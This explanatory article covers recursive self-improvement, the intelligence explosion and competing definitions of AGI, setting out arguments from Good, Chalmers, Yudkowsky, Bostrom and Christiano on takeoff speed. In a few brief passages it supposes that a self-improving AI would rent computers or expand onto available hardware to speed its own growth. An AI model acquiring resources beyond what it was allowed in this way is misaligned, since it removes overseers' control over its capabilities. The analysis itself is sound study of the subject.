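# Recursive self-improvement, the intelligence explosion and the pace of research on artificial general intelligence

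## What recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion and general intelligence mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system helps to make a more capable system, which is in turn better at making the next one. If this happened fast enough, it might produce an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine ability to far beyond the human level. In futurism, the singularity is the upheaval that people expect to follow such an explosion, though the word has other senses. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, arrange the three as a causal chain, with self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state, though any stage could fail to lead to the next.

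For decades, people have claimed that a machine with general intelligence, able to reason about its own design, would improve itself, and that each improvement would help it make the next. People have also long claimed that very little research aims at general intelligence and that progress towards it is slow.

### What counts as self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" covers three different processes. A program may rewrite its own code, an AI system may design and build a separate successor, or human researchers may use AI tools to build the next system, which then gives them better tools for the following round.

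In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Roman Yampolskiy (2015) reserves the word "recursive" for a system that gets better at improving itself as well as at its task, and that could replace its whole method several times. Programs that rewrite their own code are common, but many don't improve by doing so. Yampolskiy cites viruses that alter their code to hide from detection software. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions to a problem, does get better at a fixed goal, but its underlying method stays the same and its gains shrink once the easy ones are gone. Little of a recursively self-improving system's original code would survive, which makes it hard to say what the "self" is. Yampolskiy therefore pictures a system trying to create a different system that serves the same goals better, so that rewriting itself is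 much the same as building a successor.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) approaches recursive self-improvement as an AI system building its successor, and describes a small-scale attempt. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could (a model that learns from text to produce more text) in its computing environment, and it did so from a single prompt. When Conitzer then asked for improvements, the system tried and evaluated a range of them, with some success. The process was not recursive, however, because the new model was nowhere near as capable as the system that built it and could not have taken over the work.

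The definition is hardest to apply when human researchers use AI tools to improve AI. Yampolskiy called this "indirect" recursive improvement, and in 2015 he doubted that it was self-improvement, because the scientists themselves did not change. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes John Thickstun of Cornell University, who points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. It also reports that the leading companies disagree on the definition, with some counting any feedback from AI into the making of models and others requiring AI to do the work fully autonomously.

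Conitzer ran into the difficulty of defining recursive self-improvement at a workshop in October 2026, in a group asked to list the conditions for going ahead with it. The members soon had to ask whether the term still applies if people carry out some of the steps, or if the AI does everything and people only supply hardware and approve proposals. On the wide definition, where an AI system need only help, the process is already under way and the important question is how strong the feedback is. On the strict definition, it has not yet started. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity to improve.

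### Getting better at a task and getting better at improving

Yampolskiy illustrates the difference with an optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run and makes the result faster. If the compiler is run on its own source code, it may become 20 per cent faster. A second round may add perhaps 3 per cent, and after a few more rounds there is no further gain. The compiler now runs faster but applies the same optimisations as before, so it is no better at finding improvements. On Yampolskiy's account, buying more memory for an AI system is similar, whereas a system that engineered a faster type of memory would be improving in the relevant sense.

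Now suppose that the ability to improve does rise. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* gives the usual illustration: an AI that becomes 10 per cent smarter becomes, in theory, 10 per cent faster at making itself smarter. The arithmetic is worth following. Let every new version be 10 per cent more able than the last. If human researchers take a year over each version, ability grows by 10 per cent a year and doubles in a little over seven years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If instead the system does the research, at a speed in proportion to its ability, the first new version takes 12 months, the next 10.9 and the one after that 9.9. Ability doubles after about five and a half years, doubles again in under three more, and then again in less than a year and a half. The time for all the versions together is

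12 × (1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + …) = 132 months,

so infinitely many of them would fit into eleven years.

Singular growth is growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if its equation held throughout. No physical process reaches infinity, because the equation stops holding first. Super-exponential growth is a broader term for any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. If ability grew by 10 per cent one year, 11 per cent the next, then 12 per cent and so on, its growth would be super-exponential, but ability would stay finite at every date.

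This example assumes that each version takes the same amount of work. If each version instead needed 10 per cent more work than the last, the extra work would cancel the extra ability, and every version would still take 12 months. Feedback therefore leads to an explosion only if ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has done much to spread the idea of recursive self-improvement, made a related distinction in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He called human culture a "weakly" self-improving process because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but people's brains stay the same. In a "strongly" self-improving process, the improvements make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky did not think this guaranteed a fast start, because a weak AI could improve only small parts of itself and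 human programmers would do nearly all the work in the early stages. He also thought the history of human culture would be a poor guide to the speed of later progress.

### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a small family of tasks. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, lists reading zip codes, detecting credit card fraud and filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to learn and reason across roughly the range of tasks that people can. The "roughly" hides a good deal of disagreement, as some of the definitions that Toner collected in 2026 show:

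- OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asks for AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sets a higher bar: all the cognitive capabilities that people have, not most of them.
- François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, looks for a system that can efficiently acquire skills outside its training data.

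A system that did most paid work well but was slow to learn anything unfamiliar would meet OpenAI's definition and fail Chollet's. Toner thinks such gaps mattered little while AI was far short of all the definitions, and "general" served mainly as a contrast with the narrow systems of the day. But AI has turned out to be very strong in some areas and weak in others, so it may meet different definitions years apart. By early 2026, some serious people were saying that AGI had arrived, and others that it was a decade or more away. Toner would rather drop the term and name particular milestones, such as fully automated AI research. That milestone is probably more useful than AGI for thinking about an intelligence explosion.

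Testing does not settle what artificial general intelligence means. Amelia Hardy, a computer scientist at Stanford University, says in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that it is hard to know whether a test measures what its makers care about, as it is with IQ tests for people.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports a more basic objection from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who holds that there is no single general intelligence to build. Different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, and are poor long-term planners for related reasons. Gopnik considers AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan". This is an objection to the idea that intelligence is one quantity a machine could increase without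 limit, but a weaker objection to self-improvement itself. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky also rejects the search for a single essence of intelligence and describes the mind as a system of many specialised parts, yet he expects a machine with the right parts to be able to improve them.

### Three senses of "singularity"

People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools.

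One school of thought uses "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion itself. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong form of this view claims that the loop has a threshold, like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, the improvements keep multiplying, but if the average is below one, the process dies out. At an average of 0.9, for example, a single improvement would lead to about ten in total, including itself, before the process stopped.

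Another school uses "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the term, used it this way. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our models must be discarded", because minds greater than human ones will be driving events. In the strong version of this view, nobody can predict what a superhuman mind would do without being at least as smart. That seems too strong, since a weak chess player can predict that a champion will win without being able to predict the champion's moves.

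The remaining school, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change steadily accelerates because new technology helps people develop more technology, as it has for thousands of years. The strong version adds that this change follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions, including human-level AI, will arrive.

The three ideas support each other in their mild forms but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future stays predictable and that an intelligence explosion does not change the trend. Evidence for steady acceleration is therefore not necessarily evidence for an explosion.

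An intelligence explosion in the laboratory also need not cause immediate upheaval outside it. Conitzer quotes a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, which says that recursive self-improvement would not by itself suggest an immediate change in industry or markets. Anthropic notes in the post that more intelligence cannot reveal any sooner what a drug does over decades of use.

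### A short history of the ideas

The word "singularity" is older than the argument about superhuman machines. Vinge cites the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation in which the computing pioneer John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann appears to have meant ordinary progress, not superhuman machines.

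The British mathematician I. J. Good first described the intelligence explosion in print in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated 1965 but sometimes 1966. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine, one that surpassed people at all intellectual activities, would design even better machines. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

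Vinge's essay followed in 1993, for a symposium sponsored by NASA. It added computer networks, links between brains and computers, and biological enhancement to the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Vinge also made an unusually precise forecast, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. That period has not yet ended, though the date Good gave has passed.

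Around 2001 Yudkowsky turned the argument into something closer to a design goal with the idea of a seed AI, a first system designed to understand and improve itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he considered it most likely that such a system would become superintelligent very quickly. The term AGI spread in the same decade, partly through the same people. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits its popularity to a 2007 book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who took the name from Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. Yudkowsky had written the 2002 paper on seed AI for that book, a collection Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin.

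Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defined an intelligence explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more intelligent than humanity as a whole. The idea remained theoretical for about another decade. Looking back in November 2026, Conitzer finds the change since then jarring. Start-ups such as Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence now openly pursue self-improving AI, and the largest AI companies are also aiming for it.

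### How the two claims fit together

If an intelligence explosion needs a general agent, meaning a system that can pursue goals across many kinds of task, and if few people are building one and their progress is slow, then the explosion is reassuringly far off. The first premise comes from a 2002 paper by Yudkowsky, who treats general intelligence as a prerequisite for seed AI and warns that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

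This reassurance no longer holds if either premise is false. An AI system might not need to be general to start the loop. Financial Express says such a system need not write poetry or understand emotion, and only has to be better than people at machine learning research. In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* listed a similar possibility among those a cautious designer should plan for, an open-ended growth of complexity in self-modifying systems that lack general intelligence. But research requires many abilities, and a machine that could do all of it might in effect be general.

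The premise about research is more likely to become outdated, because a shortage of researchers can end and a small field can move fast. Toner dates one change to November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, because it was general in a way that earlier AI systems had not been, though it was not at human level in most ways.

None of this would show that an explosion is near. It would only remove a reason for thinking one is distant, and self-improvement might level off however soon AGI arrives. J. Storrs Hall pointed out in 2007 that even if people can build a mind equal to their own, and that mind can do the same, it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit.

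As of December 2026, the premise about research looks out of date and the premise about generality is disputed. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) recounts that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly through AI assistance. Yet people still direct the work. In a paper from the research organisation RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

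## The case that a general agent able to redesign itself would improve explosively

The argument for an intelligence explosion is about sixty years old, and its best-known statement takes up only a few lines of Good's paper. Set out in numbered steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
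3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Everything before the word "unquestionably" is hard to object to, but the passage contains no argument that a machine that "could design even better machines" would lead to an explosion.

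Good's argument is incomplete, because a machine that designs better machines than people can may not be able to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) addresses this gap in *The Singularity*. Suppose people built the machine. Since it is a better designer than they are, it can design something more intelligent than the best machine they can build. It is itself no more intelligent than that best machine, because people built it, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. For an explosion, each successor must be able to do the same. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that this repetition is only implicit in Good. Even endless repetition would not be enough if the gains shrank quickly, or if each one took much longer than the last.

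Chalmers's 2012 reply to his commentators, also called *The Singularity*, parodies Good's argument using a point made by a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher is someone trained to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Few people would expect one. Chalmers doubts that anyone could train a superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, because the brain's capacity limits what they can learn. Anyone who accepts Good's argument therefore has to explain why designing machines is different. The most promising answer is probably that a designer can change every part of the next machine, whereas a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing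 brain.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a sceptic would have to say which part was wrong. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then claims that:

- there will be AI before long;
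- if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after;
- if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The time limits are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers's main reason for expecting human-level AI is that the brain is a machine. If people learn to simulate it closely enough, the simulation will behave as intelligently as the original. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the simulation is conscious. He also argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers with foresight should manage it much faster. In 2012 he gave this argument a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had raised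 the problem of selection effects. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, the only beings who can ask about it live where it did, so the fact that it evolved on Earth may not show that it is easy to produce.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Brain simulation may not be either, because beyond some point making a simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks much more extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Developers also use it to build today's leading systems, which makes the step from AI to AI+ one of the easier premises to accept.

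All three premises carry the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, and a decision by an AI+ that building a successor was against its interests. Chalmers thought motives against building such systems were the most likely obstacle to an explosion, though he was unsure how long a ban could hold. Cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point agreed, in a discussion with him, that their government would not prevent the research because it would fear that a foreign power would get there first.

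The qualification is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion weaker than it sounds. Chalmers also counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, and he concedes that it is not always clear whether circumstances stop a system from using a capacity or mean that it never had the capacity. If a lack of computing power stopped the process after two generations, a defender could say that the argument was sound and a defeater had intervened. A critic could fairly reply that the machines were never able to improve themselves explosively in the world as it is.

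### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers fills the gap in Good's argument at the step from AI+ to AI++. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. Chalmers argues that AI₁ will create an AI₂ that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, that AI₂ will create an AI₃ in the same way, and that every AIₙ will likewise create an AIₙ₊₁. By induction, the series has no last member, so it eventually reaches AI++.

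Each step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its makers, it can design a system at least 10 per cent more intelligent than any they could design.

The next table shows what happens if this holds and if it fails. Intelligence starts at 100. In one case, every generation gains 10 per cent. In another, Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, the gain halves each generation. The last column shows an intermediate case, where the gain is 10 per cent divided by the generation number.

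| Generation | Gains of 10, 10, 10, 10 … per cent | Gains of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … per cent | Gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 133 | 118 | 119 |
| 10 | 259 | 121 | 133 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121 | 156 |

With constant gains, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation. With gains that halve each generation, it never rises more than about 21 per cent above that level. In the intermediate case, intelligence has no upper limit but takes about 620 generations to double. An explosion therefore requires gains that stay large as well as continue without end.

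The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound because a series of ever smaller gains can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, since each system must beat the last by at least δ. This reply is logically correct but leaves open whether there will always be a next system that much better, which Chalmers acknowledges.

He has several reasons for thinking that there will be, at least for long enough. It would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence. A designer who runs out of small improvements to one design can sometimes switch to a quite different one. Small differences between designers can also make huge differences to what they design. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, which an average person would not have done. And the thesis only needs to hold for one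 class of systems over perhaps a hundred generations.

The Turing example is weak support for the proportionality thesis. Turing had mathematical training and other people's results to build on, so his brain was not the only difference. More importantly, the example compares two designers facing the same problem at the same time, while the thesis is about successive designers, each of whom starts after the previous one has made the easier improvements.

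In 2012 Chalmers wrote that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, and that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. Ord observes that recent economic models often describe AI becoming more efficient, so that the same computers can do more work, and that there is still no model of an explosion in intelligence itself.

The induction is also over generations rather than years, so it doesn't show that AI++ would come soon. To argue that it would, Chalmers adds that an AI+ would probably run on hardware much faster than the brain. Even if human intelligence is already close to the best possible, a machine might do in one second what hundreds of gifted scientists did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and Chalmers thinks such a machine would come very close to AI++.

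### If intelligence is not one quantity

All this treats intelligence as something a single number can measure. If Alison Gopnik is right that there is no single general intelligence, a figure such as "10 per cent more intelligent" is meaningless. Chalmers adds that even if the proportionality thesis holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

He replies that the argument does not depend on intelligence. It needs a capacity, G, that amplifies itself, and another capacity, H, that people care about and that rises with G. G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

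Let G(x) be how much of the capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest level of it in any system that x can create. G is self-amplifying if people can create a system with more of it than they have, and if any system in the series with, say, 1.1 times another's G also has at least 1.1 times the other's G′. Suppose that people build a machine with 1.1 times their own programming ability. The machine can then create systems at least 1.1 times as good at programming as the best that people can create. Since the machine is one of the systems that people can create, its successor can be at least 1.1 times as good as the machine. The same reasoning applies to the successor, and so on.

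H need not rise in proportion to G, because Chalmers requires only that a large enough rise in G would produce any given rise in H. If a hundredfold rise in scientific reasoning (H) took a thousandfold rise in programming ability (G), the process would need 73 generations instead of 49, with each generation improving programming ability by 10 per cent.

This seems a good answer to the claim that an explosion makes no sense without a single general intelligence. It answers Gopnik less completely, because whether abilities rise together is a question of fact, and they may not in machines even where they do in people. Chalmers accepts this, and grants that programming ability could perhaps explode without any improvement in the ability to make peace or to be wise. But he expects enough abilities to rise together to make the result interesting, partly because a brilliant designer that lacked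 some ability might still be able to build a system that had it.

### Feeding the gains back into the improver

Chalmers mainly asks whether the gains can continue, while Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, concentrates on how large they are and how fast they come. He describes the process as cognitive reinvestment, in which a system uses mental work to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more mental work.

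Yudkowsky does not argue that minds behave like uranium, but he uses the first nuclear reactor to show that the speed of a feedback process depends on how long each return takes to arrive, as well as on its size. Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and without these the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced a ratio of 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

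Yudkowsky expects a rational AI system to look for fast returns first. It could get them by rewriting its own software or renting existing computers, whereas waiting for a new chip factory would delay them. He compares an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by 0.1 per cent in an hour. Reinvested every hour for a year, the second would grow more than six thousandfold.

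Some evidence suggests that software alone can yield large gains. Yudkowsky cites Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It had a rating of around 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor running at 2.4 billion, so it was some 500 points stronger with about a fifth of the computing power. But human programmers found those improvements, in a game with fixed rules and a clear score, and the comparison doesn't show whether a program could have found them.

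Yudkowsky expects rapid improvement mainly because of a contrast he drew in 2002 between human culture, which leaves brains unchanged, and a process that improves the improver. People could not use what they gained from farming, science or computers to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI system could use its gains to improve itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with Moore's law, the long-standing trend for computer chips to become more powerful at a steady rate. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months, and that programs running on the latest chips then replace them. The first doubling takes 18 months, but the programs then work twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. By this arithmetic, every later doubling arrives within 36 months of the start. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the figure, and he expects better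 algorithms to matter more than faster chips, but he does believe that a trend which depends on engineers should steepen when the engineers speed up. When he put a similar point to Ray Kurzweil, Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers became more intelligent, but Yudkowsky sees no reason why the two rates should match.

However, nobody has directly measured how hard chips are to improve, and critics have objected to arguing from unmeasured quantities. When the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject in late 2008, Hanson preferred to extend measured trends.

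Yudkowsky concludes that a self-improving mind working alone will get stuck if it is too weak to find significant improvements, but will improve explosively if it is strong enough for each improvement to help it find more. Some minds might make slow and steady progress in between, but he expects that range to be narrow, and any mind in it to be moving towards the explosive side. The AI-assisted research of 2026 does not test this prediction, because people still direct it and do much of the work. Yudkowsky thinks the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence could be years, months, days or seconds.

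### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky uses human evolution to judge how hard intelligence is to improve when gains don't feed back into the improver, as a baseline for working out what happens when they do. Evolution suits this purpose because natural selection worked in essentially the same way throughout. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the one before, progress should have slowed drastically. He finds no sign of such a slowdown. On his round figures, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million from there to *Homo sapiens*.

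Yudkowsky admits that the names of fossils don't measure intelligence, so he adds an argument from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking is worth little, the species should save the energy and evolve a smaller brain. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So for much of the time they were growing, better thinking must have been worth the increasing energy it required.

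The mathematics of natural selection also suggests that returns on improvements to the brain did not diminish sharply. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance and needs 768 generations. If improvements to the brain had become so hard that each brought an advantage of only 0.3 per cent, the chance would have fallen to 0.6 per cent and the time would have risen to nearly 7,700 generations, or about 190,000 years at 25 years per generation. The brain's evolution would then have nearly stopped, but it continued.

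This argument makes ingenious use of limited evidence, but natural selection favors reproductive success, not intelligence itself. If early humans strongly preferred clever mates, a tiny gain in intelligence might have brought a large gain in fitness, and the returns in intelligence could have been falling all along. Yudkowsky allows for this possibility but thinks it requires a rather contrived reading of the record.

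A more serious problem is that the largest gain may have been a one-time event. People, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon, but doing so took language, writing and a large population that could build on earlier discoveries. If most of the human advantage came from starting to share knowledge, an AI system trained on that knowledge could not gain as much by repeating the step. Yudkowsky replies that every improvement happens only once, and that it would be odd if so young a species had already made all the important ones. People cannot copy a skill directly between brains, add memory when they need it or rewrite the way they think. He is probably right that gains of this kind remain, but his argument doesn't show how large they are.

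The fossil record also ends at the human level, whereas the dispute is about what lies beyond it. Yudkowsky sees no reason why improvement should become much harder at just that point, given how badly people do at simple mental tasks such as multiplying two three-digit numbers. He adds that engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds, such as the freely rotating wheel. These points make it plausible that engineers could build much better minds than ours, but they are much weaker evidence about how quickly a machine would reach that level.

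### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts these considerations into one ratio. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, treats the book and Chalmers's paper as the leading philosophical defences of an explosion, though he rejects the growth assumptions behind them. Bostrom's ratio is:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

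Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up if optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance.

Bostrom expects the effort going into improving a system to jump once the system does most of that work itself. Suppose that the human developers supply 100 units of effort and their system supplies one. If the system becomes twice as able, the total rises from 101 to 102, an increase of about 1 per cent. If the developers still supply 100 units later but the system supplies 900, the same doubling raises the total from 1,000 to 1,900, an increase of 90 per cent. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

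Recalcitrance would have to rise almost as steeply to keep the pace of improvement from increasing. Bostrom thought it might instead be low at the critical time. Developers might be missing only one important idea, plenty of computers might already be available for the system to expand onto, and the system could quickly read much of what people have written.

The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance is useful for sorting out disagreements. In Chalmers's example of halving gains, for instance, recalcitrance grows faster than optimisation power. But the ratio doesn't predict anything by itself, because there is no independent way to measure recalcitrance. People mostly infer it from the speed of past progress, which may not show how hard the next improvements are.

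### Why the improver would have to be general

Good's machine is general by definition, since it surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Yudkowsky also includes generality in his definition of intelligence, which is the ability to reach goals efficiently across many domains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Designing a mind is likely to need such range. It may take mathematics to find a better learning method, programming to implement it, experiments to test it and knowledge of hardware to make it run fast.

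A system that could do only one of these things would improve one part of its design until the other parts held it back. Yudkowsky illustrates this with meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three and so on, so nine meals take 54 units. If a machine then made buns without any work, the same 54 units still wouldn't produce a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs alone take 55. A narrow optimiser is limited in much the same way. Yampolskiy's compiler, which runs out of ways to speed itself up after a few rounds, is an even simpler case.

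Chalmers says that AI systems deliberately limited to certain tasks may not be feasible, because the best path to intelligence may lead through general intelligence. He adds that any intelligence explosion involving such systems would be limited in the same way as they are.

These arguments leave open whether a system must be general before the process can start. Yudkowsky considers Good's starting point far higher than necessary. He thinks that a specialised programming system with less general intelligence than a mouse might be able to improve itself significantly, though it might then get stuck. Chalmers finds people the clearest example of a system able to start the process, but allows that it could begin well below the human level. His candidate for a self-amplifying capacity is programming ability, which is much narrower than general intelligence. Generality may therefore matter more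 for how far the process goes than for how it begins. A system that is good only at AI research might start the feedback, and it would acquire the other abilities along the way if they improve with its research ability or if it can build successors that have them.

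## The case that automated AI research will speed progress up by degrees

Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky mostly wrote about a machine that redesigns itself or builds its own successor. Many people who now expect AI to speed up its own development are thinking of a whole company. Its researchers, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), tests and data centres together produce a better model, which then does more of the work on the next one. No single agent has to understand its own design. On this view, AI research speeds up a little at first and a great deal later, so people get some warning.

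A gradual speed-up can still lead to very fast progress. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about researcher Tom Davidson's model, describes early AI systems that speed research up slightly, later ones that help more, and near-human systems that do most of the research. Suppose people working without AI would need a year for each of four equal stretches of progress, and AI makes research 1.1 times as fast during the first, then 1.5, 3 and 10 times as fast. The stretches would then take about eleven months, eight months, four months and five weeks.

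### Christiano's continuity argument

The best-known defence of this view is the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* by Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. "Takeoff" means the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. Robin Hanson had argued for gradual progress against Yudkowsky in 2008, but he expected the first human-level AI to be an uploaded human brain. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, and Christiano became the main defender of the gradual view, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

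Christiano mainly argues that someone will build an AI system that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is great at it. The mediocre system will already speed up research, so growth should accelerate visibly before it becomes extreme. He expects such intermediate systems partly because of competition. If it is worth spending a vast sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth spending half that sum to train a slightly worse one, which could still transform the economy and earn huge profits. A sudden jump would require every investor to miss that chance.

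Christiano also proposed counting takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the usual rate of about 3 per cent. Even a "slow" takeoff would be unlike anything in economic history. He pointed out that a slow takeoff would bring large changes sooner than a fast one, because weaker systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones existed. He expected the whole process to take only a few years.

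One objection is that a small change in brain design seems to have caused the enormous jump in ability from chimpanzees to people. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology, and that a trait not under selection can change abruptly as a side effect of something else. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can. His reply is a good reason not to treat human evolution as a forecast for AI, but it doesn't show that usefulness will rise smoothly.

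### Three loops that turn at different speeds

Davidson quantified the gradual view in 2023 with a model centred on computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as an early formal account of takeoff. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20 per cent of economic tasks to when it could do all of them. He gave about a 15 per cent chance that this would take less than a year, even without a sudden breakthrough.

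Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, later separated three ways in which AI could speed up its own development:

- In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, data and training methods, which produce better AI.
- In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI.
- In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help to build more chip factories and the industries that supply them.

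The software loop is the fastest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Existing factories may be able to make a new chip design, but expanding production means building new factories, so the production loop is the slowest.

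Forethought argues that the hardware loops matter even if the software loop runs out of improvements, because they could keep progress accelerating, though from a slower start. They would also be easier to notice, since a boom in chip factories would involve many firms and countries, while one company could run the software loop inside its own data centres.

Cunningham and colleagues add a financial feedback loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power and data, and these make AI more capable. This already happens within individual AI companies, whether or not AI has much effect on the wider economy.

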